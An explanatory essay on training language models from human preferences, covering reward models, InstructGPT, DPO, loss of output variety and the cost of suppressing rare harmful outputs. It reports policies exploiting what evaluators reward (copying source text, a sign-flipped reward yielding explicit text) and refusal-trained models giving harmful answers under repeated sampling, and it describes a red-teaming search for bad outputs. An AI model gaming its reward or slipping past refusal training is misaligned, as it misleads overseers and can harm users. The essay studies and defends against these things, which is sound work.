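A reinforcement learning system might need feedback on hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and having someone watch all of it would be far too expensive. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), showed that a reward model could remove most of this work. Their systems learned to control simulated robots and play Atari video games with people judging less than 1% of what the systems did.

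An evaluator watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually in three to five seconds. The researchers used 700 comparisons for each of eight robot tasks and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. Each experiment with outside evaluators took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. On the robot tasks, policies trained this way did nearly as well as policies trained on the task's true reward, which the researchers had hidden from the reward model.

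The Atari results were more mixed. In Q*bert the policy never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. In the driving game Enduro, training on human judgement worked better than training a comparable algorithm on the game's own score. A policy making random moves rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns points, but evaluators gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking.

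The method could also train behaviour for which no reward existed. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do repeated backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Anyone can watch two attempts and choose the better one, even though a formula for a good backflip would be hard to write and nobody could demonstrate one with the robot's body.

The language projects saved labour in the same way. For the novel-continuation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 human choices, each among four continuations. The policy wrote 2 million continuations during training, or 400 scored outputs for every human choice. The Reddit project's ratio was only about 15 to 1, but a developer can reuse the same reward model for several training runs without new judgements, as long as the scores remain reliable.

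Reading takes much of an evaluator's time, so researchers also try to learn more from each prompt. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers asked evaluators to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons, though the evaluator reads the prompt only once. These comparisons overlap. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits of information, about half what 36 independent comparisons could carry. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted: it learned the examples too closely and did worse on new ones.

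The InstructGPT project used about 33,000 prompts for these rankings. For reinforcement learning it used another 31,000, with no human labels at all.

Christiano and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of judgements needed by choosing which clips to show people. They trained several reward models and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random, although it seems sensible, since a comparison with a predictable result gives the reward model little new information.

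People can't do all the judging at the start. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, some policies for the game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so rallies became extremely long. The comparisons used to train the reward model had included no such play. Ziegler and colleagues found a similar problem with Reddit summaries. About two-thirds of the time, evaluators preferred a policy trained with continuing feedback to one trained on judgements of the original model's outputs. Continuing feedback made no noticeable difference for the novel continuations, but those tasks needed little data and mostly involved a change of tone. How often people must judge new outputs therefore depends a lot on the task.

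### How this differs from imitation

Chaudhari and colleagues call training on human-written answers a "behaviorist" approach, because it copies behaviour without accounting for the goal behind it. RLHF is meant to infer the goal from people's choices and then train the model to pursue it.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model that imitates people perfectly will repeat it in half of its answers. The model should know about the misconception but not repeat it. Suppose evaluators prefer the correct answer 95% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 3. With b = 1, the best policy then gives the correct answer 95% of the time, without anyone writing a new answer for it to copy.

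Imitation and RLHF also minimise the KL divergence in opposite directions. Imitation minimises the divergence from the human answers to the model, which heavily penalises the model for giving a low probability to anything a person wrote. Training therefore pushes the model to cover all the human answers, including the bad ones. RLHF minimises the divergence from the policy to p*, which penalises the policy for writing things that p* makes improbable. The policy can safely leave out some good answers as long as the ones it does write are good.

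Developers usually use both demonstrations and comparisons. For InstructGPT, evaluators first wrote example answers, and the imitation training set contained about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model was the starting point for the policy and the reward model, and the reference model for the KL penalty. Imitation gives the policy a reasonable chance of producing answers worth comparing, and training on the comparisons then helps it produce the better ones more often.

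### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. Rafailov and colleagues start with the formula for p* and rearrange it to give the reward:

r(y) = b × log(p*(y) / p₀(y)) + b × log Z

Z is impractical to calculate because it covers every possible output. But it is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it disappears when you subtract one reward from the other. Substituting the difference into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy:

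loss = −log σ( b × log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − b × log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)) )

The policy's own probabilities now serve as the reward. In the beach example with b = 1, the best policy makes B about 1.64 times as likely as before and A about 0.60 times as likely. The difference between the logarithms of these two numbers is 1, which corresponds to a 73% preference for B. DPO can therefore match the evaluators' preferences without giving B a separate score.

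Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The updates are largest for pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could start producing poor text. DPO with the weighting did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions, in experiments on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

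DPO mainly saves computation. It doesn't need to train a reward model or generate text during training, but people still have to make the comparisons. It also can't learn directly from prompts that nobody has judged, whereas InstructGPT used 31,000 of them.

DPO can also fail to constrain outputs missing from the comparisons. If evaluators compare only A and B, the loss depends only on how the probabilities of A and B change relative to each other. A policy that wrote another output, C, half the time could have the same loss as one that almost never wrote it. Ordinary RLHF samples from the policy during training, so a policy that wrote C much more often than the reference model would incur a KL penalty.

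Liu and colleagues conclude from recent theory that neither DPO nor training a separate reward model is always better. DPO is most attractive when the policy can represent people's preferences well, while a separate reward model can do better when comparisons are scarce. A developer who chooses DPO to save computing may therefore need more human judgements to get the same result.

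## Why human judgement makes language generation trainable

People have to judge prose because, according to step 3 of the argument, no formula can tell good prose from bad. If one could, developers could train a language model on it and wouldn't need human comparisons.

### How automatic scores fail

BLEU and ROUGE measure overlap with human-written text. A summary of the beach post therefore scores no higher for mentioning the bicycles, which the author's own summary leaves out, but it does score higher for repeating the author's exaggerated "terrified".

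The human-written text can also be a poor standard. Stiennon and colleagues found that evaluators preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the summary from the news site. When the researchers examined 20 articles where this preference was strong, 13 of the site's summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. A model trained to maximise ROUGE against these summaries would learn to leave out key points and add outside information too.

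The team also measured how often the summary with the higher ROUGE score was the one evaluators preferred. This was true for about 57% of pairs from models trained by imitation, where guessing would give 50%. For pairs from the policy trained on human judgements, the figure fell to about 50%, so ROUGE was no better than guessing at comparing these better summaries. Ranking them by the probability a language model assigned to each also matched evaluators' preferences only 50% of the time, while the reward model's rankings still matched 62% of the time.

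A weak score does more damage when a developer optimises it, because optimisation selects the texts that the score overrates. Stiennon and colleagues generated many summaries of each post, kept the one with the highest score and asked evaluators to judge its quality. As they generated more summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they chose by ROUGE than when they chose by the reward model.

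Even a simple rule can fail on texts its designer didn't have in mind. OpenAI's code for continuing passages from novels gave a score of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in the right place. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, adapted the code to compose music in a text notation and described the results in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*. The notation rarely uses full stops, so every tune scored −1 and the model couldn't learn anything until Branwen removed the rule.

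### Judging text and writing it

Branwen's essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Aaronson points out that if they could in practice, writing a Shakespeare-quality play would reduce to the seemingly easier problem of writing a program that recognises one. Nobody has such a program for plays, or for summaries of dating worries. A reward model is an attempt to build one from examples of people's choices.

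This works only if people can recognise good text more reliably than they can write it. That is plausible for the beach post, where an evaluator can see at once that a summary mocks the man. It is less clearly true when a fluent summary contains a false detail.

Stiennon and colleagues give an example in which it is hard to choose the better of two summaries. The original post is by a woman whose mother left when she was 14 and who is about to shop for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. She is afraid of offending her by crying about not having a mother, and she is also struggling to organise her bridal party. One summary mentions both problems but adds that she is unsure whether to try on dresses, which she never says. The other is accurate but leaves out most of the post, saying only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law. Four evaluators chose the first summary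 and three chose the second.

The summary with the false detail won by four votes to three. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes alone gives that summary a reward about 0.29 higher than the other, so training would push the policy slightly towards it. The researchers picked this case from ten disagreements because it showed the conflict clearly, and most comparisons are easier. But the case shows that evaluators can notice an error and still consider it less serious than an omission.

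The instructions encouraged this trade-off. They listed the qualities of a good summary roughly in order of importance, with capturing the essence of the post first and accuracy third. On a separate scale for accuracy alone, a summary with any unsupported statement, however small, could score at most 5 out of 7. A developer who cares most about accuracy could therefore get different judgements from the same people by asking a different question.

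The researchers also asked evaluators to write down what they thought each summary meant before they read the post. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. On the hardest pairs, the researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time, but this rose to about 95% in cases they had discussed. Some of the increase may have been deference to a persuasive colleague, but it still suggests that people's standards are more alike than their first judgements show, even if none of them could write those standards down as a formula.

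### Style and summaries in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues first tested the method on style, training GPT-2 to continue passages from novels in a happy or descriptive way. The model read 32 to 64 tokens and wrote the next 24. The method needed very little data. After training with 5,000 human choices, the model wrote continuations that evaluators preferred to the untuned model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices instead made no noticeable difference.

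Evaluators also preferred the policy trained on human choices to one trained on the automatic sentiment classifier in 77% of cases. The classifier had been trained on product reviews, and that training apparently transferred poorly to happy fiction.

Summarization was harder, and with 60,000 human choices the policy learned mostly to copy. It took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. It was selective about where it copied from. Its summaries began with the post's first three words 28% of the time overall, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "hello". The researchers couldn't attribute this to human feedback, because the untuned model also skipped greetings.

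Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, and 26 of the policy's contained only statements supported by the post, compared with 8 from a model trained by imitation and 6 from the untuned model. The evaluators' instructions included penalising inaccuracy but didn't mention copying.

Evaluators preferred the policy's summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news, but they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the policy's summaries. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that they had wanted the model to learn a different kind of quality from the one the evaluators were judging. The policy learned what the evaluators rewarded rather than how to write a good summary. Some evaluators may have relied on checking whether a sentence appears in the source, because that is quick.

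A programming error showed how much the judgements had also taught the model about bad text. The error reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever evaluators would like least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, which kept the text natural. Evaluators had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training, so they discovered the problem only after it had finished.

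### Better summaries in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues tried to improve the quality of the judgements. They collected comparisons in large batches, which left time to check them, and gave evaluators training, regular feedback and a shared chat room. They also started their policies from models trained to imitate Reddit users' summaries, which made the policies less likely to copy from the source text.

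Evaluators preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43%. Evaluators gave a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements a perfect score for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for an imitation model of the same size and 23% for the users' summaries.

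Some of the advantage came from length. The policies had learned to write longer summaries, which can cover more of a post within the 48-token limit. After Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, evaluators still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the users' own about 65% of the time.

The policy learned something about summaries in general from the comparisons, since it could also summarise news articles after training only on Reddit posts. Its news summaries were nearly as good as those of a model of the same size trained on news summaries, despite being about half as long.

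This is good evidence for the assumption missing from the six steps, that a model can learn to write better from people who merely recognise better writing. The policy wasn't trained to imitate any user's summary during reinforcement learning, yet people preferred its summaries to the users' own. Reddit users aren't professional editors, though, and probably wrote their summaries quickly. The experiment also doesn't show that paid time is better spent judging than writing, because the researchers couldn't afford to have people spend as long writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate as they spent judging.

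### InstructGPT in 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might ask. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. Roughly 57% of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended text or ideas, while only about 18% asked for classification or answers to questions, the tasks where automatic scores work best.

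Evaluators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. Part of the improvement therefore came from making GPT-3's existing ability easier to use.

The example answers account for another part. About 73% of the time, evaluators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a model of the same size trained only on those answers, which is the best measure here of what the comparisons added. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the source, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

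OpenAI's researchers also trained GPT-3 on two large collections of public language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Evaluators preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. This result supports step 3, because the public collections mostly contain tasks that are easy to score automatically. However, InstructGPT had an advantage, because it was trained on prompts from the same kind of customers who supplied the test prompts.

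The training carried over to requests that evaluators had rarely seen. More than 96% of the data was in English, but when someone asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote one. Given the same request, GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments. Without this carry-over, a developer would need separate judgements for every language and task.

All this took little computing compared with pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day). Training the largest InstructGPT model by reinforcement learning took 60, about 1.6% of the pretraining figure, and the imitation stage took 4.9.

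InstructGPT also learned unintended habits. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers suspected that this came partly from telling evaluators to reward humility about uncertain claims, which apparently led the reward model to favor hedged answers.

### A failure with too few ratings

Branwen's music experiment shows that training on human judgements doesn't guarantee an improvement. Between November 2019 and January 2020, Branwen collected about 7,400 ratings over 23 rounds of training a small version of GPT-2. In a final blind comparison, the trained model's music won 93 of 210 contests against music from the model before this training. That is slightly less than half, though chance could easily explain the difference.

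Ziegler and colleagues had succeeded with fewer judgements, but they had asked only for happier or more descriptive prose. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* suggests that too few ratings were the most likely cause of the failure, since judging a whole piece of music is more like judging a summary, for which Ziegler's team had used 60,000. The policy also easily found music that the reward model overrated. Poor settings could have contributed, and one person's project can't separate these causes. The failure shows that people's ability to recognise good work is of little use until a reward model has learned to recognise it too, but it doesn't weaken the claim that music has no formula.

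### The alignment tax

Training on human judgements can make a model worse at other tasks, a loss researchers call the "alignment tax". After reinforcement learning, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 at translating French into English and on several standard tests, including SQuAD and DROP, in which the model answers questions about a passage, and HellaSwag, in which it picks the most plausible continuation of a description.

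OpenAI's researchers reduced the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning:

objective = expected reward − b × KL(p ‖ p₀) + g × average log p(pretraining text)

The last term rewards the policy for continuing to predict raw text well, and g sets its weight. Adding this term made the drops in score smaller on every test. The model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but remained behind it on SQuAD, DROP and translation. Evaluators liked the answers about as much as they did without the term. Increasing the KL penalty instead worked less well, because it greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP.

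This remedy takes more computing but no additional human judgements, because the text supplies the training signal. The tax therefore adds little to the human labour that the argument is about. Developers who care more about the lost abilities than about helpful answers might still avoid the method.

### Less varied writing

Models trained to write what people like also tend to repeat themselves. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI five simple prompts for a story, running each prompt 1,000 times per model. Half of the 20,000 stories included a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had someone or something called Elias. At least one of 11 words, including "clockmaker" and "librarian", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Elias" was about 900 times as common as in a collection of 2,700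 contemporary novels.

Different models can also converge on the same ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported this for more than 70 models answering open-ended questions. In its best-known example, 25 models were asked for a metaphor involving time, and their answers supposedly formed two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute that description. In 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river and only 13.6% a weaver. Sculptors and pickpockets were both more common than weavers, and many rarer comparisons appeared, such as a glacier. They also criticise the study's measure of similarity. When two answers to the same prompt express different ideas, the measure still rates them as highly similar 20% to 32% of the time, partly because they share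 a subject and a format. The original study's pairs were rated highly similar two to three times as often, so some sameness remains.

Neither team collected answers from people. If you asked 750 people for a metaphor about time, many would probably say "river" too. The comparison with published novels makes the lighthouse result more convincing, although novelists don't usually start from the prompt "write a story".

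A comparison with the base model avoids part of this problem. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate stages. For stories, the base model's 16 answers were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones. After full post-training, that number fell to about 2.6. But a language model judge preferred the post-trained stories more than 97% of the time, so the training had made the stories better but less varied.

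The content became more alike even though the vocabulary became more varied. Counting distinct words would not have detected this loss of variety, much as ROUGE does not detect improvements in summaries.

### Where the variety goes

Training on comparisons causes only part of the loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues followed two versions of Olmo 3 through imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning with automatic rewards. They measured the variety lost at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

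| Version | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version lost most of its variety early on, when it imitated reasoning written by just two other models. The Instruct version drew on a wider range of sources and lost more during DPO, when it trained on comparisons. A GPT model judged some of these comparisons, so the figures don't isolate the effect of human evaluators.

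Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, also found a large loss from imitation. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training the larger models wrote less varied ones. More training examples made the problem worse. A large model can match its examples closely, so if they cover a narrow range of ideas, its output will too.

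Human comparisons add a bias of their own. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), evaluators tend to favour text that a base model finds likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Researchers call this "typicality bias". Suppose it adds a × log p₀(y) to each output's reward. The best policy from the previous section then becomes:

p*(y) is proportional to p₀(y)^(1 + a/b) × e^(r(y)/b)

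Suppose the reference model compares time to a river, a weaver or a pickpocket with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the three metaphors are equally good. With a = 0.1, evaluators would choose the river over the pickpocket only 52% of the time, a preference too small to notice in any single comparison. But with b = 0.05, as in the Reddit project, the exponent is 3, and this small preference is enough to change the probabilities to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05.

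In practice, policies usually fall short of the best policy, so the effect may be smaller. But collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove it, because a reward model that perfectly predicted people's choices would also reproduce their bias.

The lighthouses may have yet another cause. In Olmo 3's post-training data, Hamilton and Mimno found that only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 words. The words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for imitation, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning, compared with 88.3% of the models' own stories. The researchers speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which were common in the other stories, and leaves harmless characters such as lighthouse keepers. They haven't tested this.

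Less variety is fine when a model consistently gives the correct answer to a factual question. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding that, after training on comparisons, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, got answers that all meant the same thing. The same training becomes a problem when it makes every story alike. It can also affect people's own writing. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) describes research in which essays co-written with post-trained models were less varied than those co-written with base models.

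### Restoring variety

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called Verbalized Sampling, in which a user asks for, for example, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities may not matter much, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as simply asking the model to list many answers, and sometimes worse.

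Researchers disagree about how much prompting can increase the variety of a model's output. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reliably increased measured variety, and they argue that this undermines the case for retraining models. When Springer and colleagues asked post-trained models for several different stories at once, variety also rose but stayed below that of the base models. Both results can be true. Prompting may be enough for a writer who wants ten ideas and knows to ask for them, but it doesn't help the many people who just type "write a story".

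Springer and colleagues propose changing the training instead, by putting short descriptions of topic and content before each pretraining document. The model learns to generate a description and then a matching text. Post-training includes the descriptions but doesn't train the model to predict them, so its choice of subject stays as varied as before while its writing improves. A 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way recovered about 85% of the variety in stories that ordinary post-training had lost. The drawback is that a developer has to plan for this before pretraining.

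A developer with a finished model can adjust its weights directly. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested this on a task in which models produce words that are as unrelated as possible. Before the adjustment, each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output on average, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent in all three model families. The adjustment reduced that share by about 10 percentage points.

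Other methods change which outputs the comparisons reward. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which keeps good but rare responses when selecting training data, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. Both methods still need a separate judgement of quality, because nonsense can also be novel.

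## Why suppressing undesirable outputs takes so much human work

A policy can write excellent summaries nearly all the time and still occasionally mock someone. Stopping the mockery can take far more human judgement than improving the average summary. The bad outputs arise because a model trained on raw text also learns to write text that nobody wants (step 2). People must find and judge these outputs, and do so again as the model changes (step 4).

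### What a base model learns from bad text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested step 2 in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by controlling the amount of abusive text in a model's training data. They pretrained models with about a billion parameters on web pages already cleaned of most abuse. For some models, they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for unrestricted discussion. They then gave each model unfinished sentences that tend to provoke abuse, and an automatic classifier rated the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. The model trained only on cleaned pages scored 31, and the one that got 10% of its text from 4chan scored 46.

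The increase supports step 2, but the score of 31 also matters. Cleaning the text made the model less abusive but didn't stop it from continuing an abusive sentence in the same tone.

Without such prompts, most of what a base model writes is harmless. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) sampled 4,096 texts from a small base model with no prompt. A classifier gave the texts an average 1.4% probability of being toxic. Step 2 is therefore true, but the low rate makes step 4 harder, because someone may have to read a lot of acceptable text to find the harmful text.

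### Promoting good outputs and suppressing bad ones

To get a better summary of the beach post, a developer needs the policy to find one good summary and write it more often, even if it never finds the others. But to stop the policy from mocking the man, training has to deal with every way of mocking him: for his nerves, his inexperience, or taking a date on a bicycle, in verse, or as a fake compliment.

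In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) design a search meant to cover as many kinds of bad output as possible, whereas a policy trained to write good outputs may only need to find one or a few kinds of good output.

The failure rate is the sum of the rates of every kind of failure:

p = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

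Suppose a model produces 100 kinds of undesirable output, each at a rate of 1 in 100,000, so the total rate is 1 in 1,000. Eliminating 99 of them still leaves an average of one undesirable output in every 100,000.

Promoting good outputs suppresses bad ones to some extent, because probabilities add up to 1. If the policy writes one good summary 99.99% of the time, all other outputs share the remaining 0.01%. That may be enough for a single post, but a public model receives millions of different prompts and could fail on any of them. Training that promotes good answers must also generalize to new prompts, but when it doesn't, the model usually gives a mediocre answer rather than a harmful one.

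Average reward is also a poor measure of rare failures. If an ordinary output has a reward of 1 and a failure has a reward of −3, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 lowers the average by only 0.0004, which a developer watching only the average would be unlikely to notice.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a model fails at rate p and people judge a random sample of its outputs, they find one failure in every 1/p judgements on average, so collecting k failures takes about k/p judgements.

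Showing that failures are rare also takes many judgements. The probability that n random outputs contain no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a model fails at a low rate p, the chance of finding no failures in n independent outputs falls to 5% when np is about 3. If evaluators judge n outputs and find nothing wrong, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 judgements with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

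The table uses the earlier price of $1.30 a judgement.

| Failure rate | Judgements to collect 100 failures | Cost | Clean judgements to show the rate is no higher | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | $13,000 | 300 | $390 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | $1.3 million | 30,000 | $39,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | $130 million | 3 million | $3.9 million |

The cost of finding examples of a failure rises as the model improves. Suppose a developer spends $1.3 million to find 100 examples of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, and training on them makes the failure ten times rarer. Finding the next 100 examples will cost $13 million.

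One hundred examples may also miss many kinds of failure. If there were 100 kinds, each occurring in 1 in 100,000 outputs, judging 100,000 random outputs would yield about 100 failures for $130,000, but about 37 of the kinds wouldn't appear. After 300,000 judgements, about five kinds would still be missing.

These figures assume that evaluators see a random sample of ordinary outputs, recognise every failure and never raise a false alarm. The last assumption matters most when failures are rare. If evaluators wrongly flag 1% of acceptable outputs, a million judgements will produce about 10,000 false alarms along with the 100 real failures. The $1.30 is the price of comparing two outputs, so the total cost would halve if evaluators could flag either one, but this would hardly affect the conclusion.

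A sensible developer would instead collect failures with targeted prompts, which are much more efficient. If a set of provocative prompts makes the model fail once in 100 outputs rather than once in 10,000, collecting 100 failures costs $13,000. Software can also write the prompts. Korbak and colleagues started with a few prompts that people had written to provoke failures, then had InstructGPT write new ones modelled on those that worked best.

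Developers can also screen outputs automatically and show people only the suspicious ones. If a classifier flagged 1% of outputs and caught 90% of the failures, people would need to judge about 11,000 outputs to find 100 failures, at a cost of about $14,000. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a simple list of keywords to screen a pretraining dataset for documents about dangerous biology. The list cleared 91.58% of the dataset's documents, and a slower classifier checked the rest. If such a list worked equally well on a model's outputs without clearing any failures, people would have only about a twelfth as much to read.

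A screen tends to miss failures its designers didn't think of, and a keyword list catches little mockery. Targeted prompts find failures cheaply but don't reveal how often a model fails in ordinary use. Even after ten rounds, Korbak and colleagues' search was still finding worse and worse responses. The $1.3 million is a poor estimate of what a developer would actually spend, but it explains why developers need targeted prompts and screens, and why each new kind of failure takes more work.

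### Why training slows as failures become rare

Rare failures are difficult to train away even when a reward model does the scoring for free. Zhao and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning can lower an output's probability directly only if the policy writes that output. On average, the push on output y is

p(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

Training does little to suppress an output with a probability of one in a million, however bad its score. In the Reddit project, the policy wrote a million summaries, so a failure that rare would probably have appeared once or not at all.

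Training lowers the probability of a bad output more slowly as that output becomes rarer. Suppose a policy has one good output and one bad one, and a single adjustable number sets the odds between them. When the probability p of the bad output is small, each training step changes that number by an amount proportional to p, and a given change in the number changes p by an amount also proportional to p. Each step therefore lowers p by about c × p², where c is a constant, so 1/p rises by about c. Going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 adds 900 to 1/p, and going from there to 1 in 10,000 adds 9,000, so each tenfold reduction takes ten times as much training as the one before.

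Real policies have billions of parameters, and training can lower the probability of an unseen output indirectly. It can make other outputs more likely, or it can penalise a similar output and thereby make the unseen one less likely too. How much this helps has to be measured by experiment.

Zhao and colleagues tested the slowdown with DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2. They used a single prompt, "This man is a", and let the model add at most two tokens. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, and an output counted as bad if it contained a token from a handwritten list of mostly swear words. Because the outputs were short, they could calculate the total probability of a bad output instead of estimating it from samples. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first, then made little further progress.

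Their remedy uses a second model that learns to write bad outputs. It aims for the distribution

target(y) is proportional to p(y) × e^(−βr(y))

where p is the current policy and β sets how strongly the search favours low rewards. This resembles the formula for the best policy, with the sign of the reward reversed and the current policy in place of the reference model. In the earlier example with three summaries, training had made the mocking one as rare as 3 in 10,000. With β = 3, the second model would aim to write it 86% of the time. The policy then trains on its own outputs as usual, while a separate term lowers the probability of whatever the second model finds.

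In the DistilGPT2 experiment, the probability of a bad output kept falling throughout training and ended far lower than with standard methods. The average reward was nearly the same for every method, so it did not reflect this difference.

The researchers also trained two larger models, with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, on 20,000 prompts. Their method again gave a better balance between average performance and bad outputs, though these are small models writing at most 100 tokens. The method needs about twice as much sampling, so it worked best when more ordinary training would have brought little improvement. The second model may also struggle to learn if the policy rarely fails to begin with, and anyone who stole it would have a model trained to be harmful.

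The remedy depends on the reward model to recognise bad outputs. In the larger experiments, the researchers read examples to choose a score below which an output counted as bad. They set this threshold low to avoid catching harmless nonsense, accepting that they would miss some bad outputs. If a reward model mistakenly gives mockery a high score, the search will avoid mockery and training won't reduce it. The second model can make failures much easier to find, but only after people have trained the reward model to recognise them.

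Zhao and colleagues briefly tried searching for outputs that were likely under the original model instead of the current policy, and this worked less well. This small result suggests that failures from an old version of a model are less useful for training a new one, which supports the part of step 4 about judging again as the model changes.

### How often trained models still fail

Developers have trained public models to refuse harmful requests, and the training appears to have worked when each request is made only once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone repeats a request. They gave five such models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. None of the requests used special wording to get around this training. The table shows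 the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to about 5 of 313 requests when it answered each request once, always choosing its most likely next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to about 232 of them.

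A request counts toward these percentages whether it gets one harmful answer in 10,000 or thousands, so the 74% doesn't mean that Llama-3.1-8B usually helps with harmful requests.

An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and at this scale even a tiny error rate matters. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have received a harmful answer even if none had. Olmo-3-7B's low figure suggests that false alarms were much rarer than this, at least for its answers. The judge's errors alone also can't easily explain the large differences between models. Still, the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

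People couldn't have done this test. Each model wrote 3.13 million answers, which would cost about $4.1 million to judge at $1.30 each.

Whether such rare failures matter depends on how many people use the model. Angell and colleagues calculate that a model that fails on one request in a million will fail about once a day if it receives a million requests a day. At a billion requests a day, it would fail about 1,000 times. A harmful answer that takes thousands of attempts to get may not worry a developer who can detect and block repeated attempts. It is more worrying when anyone can download the model and run it privately.

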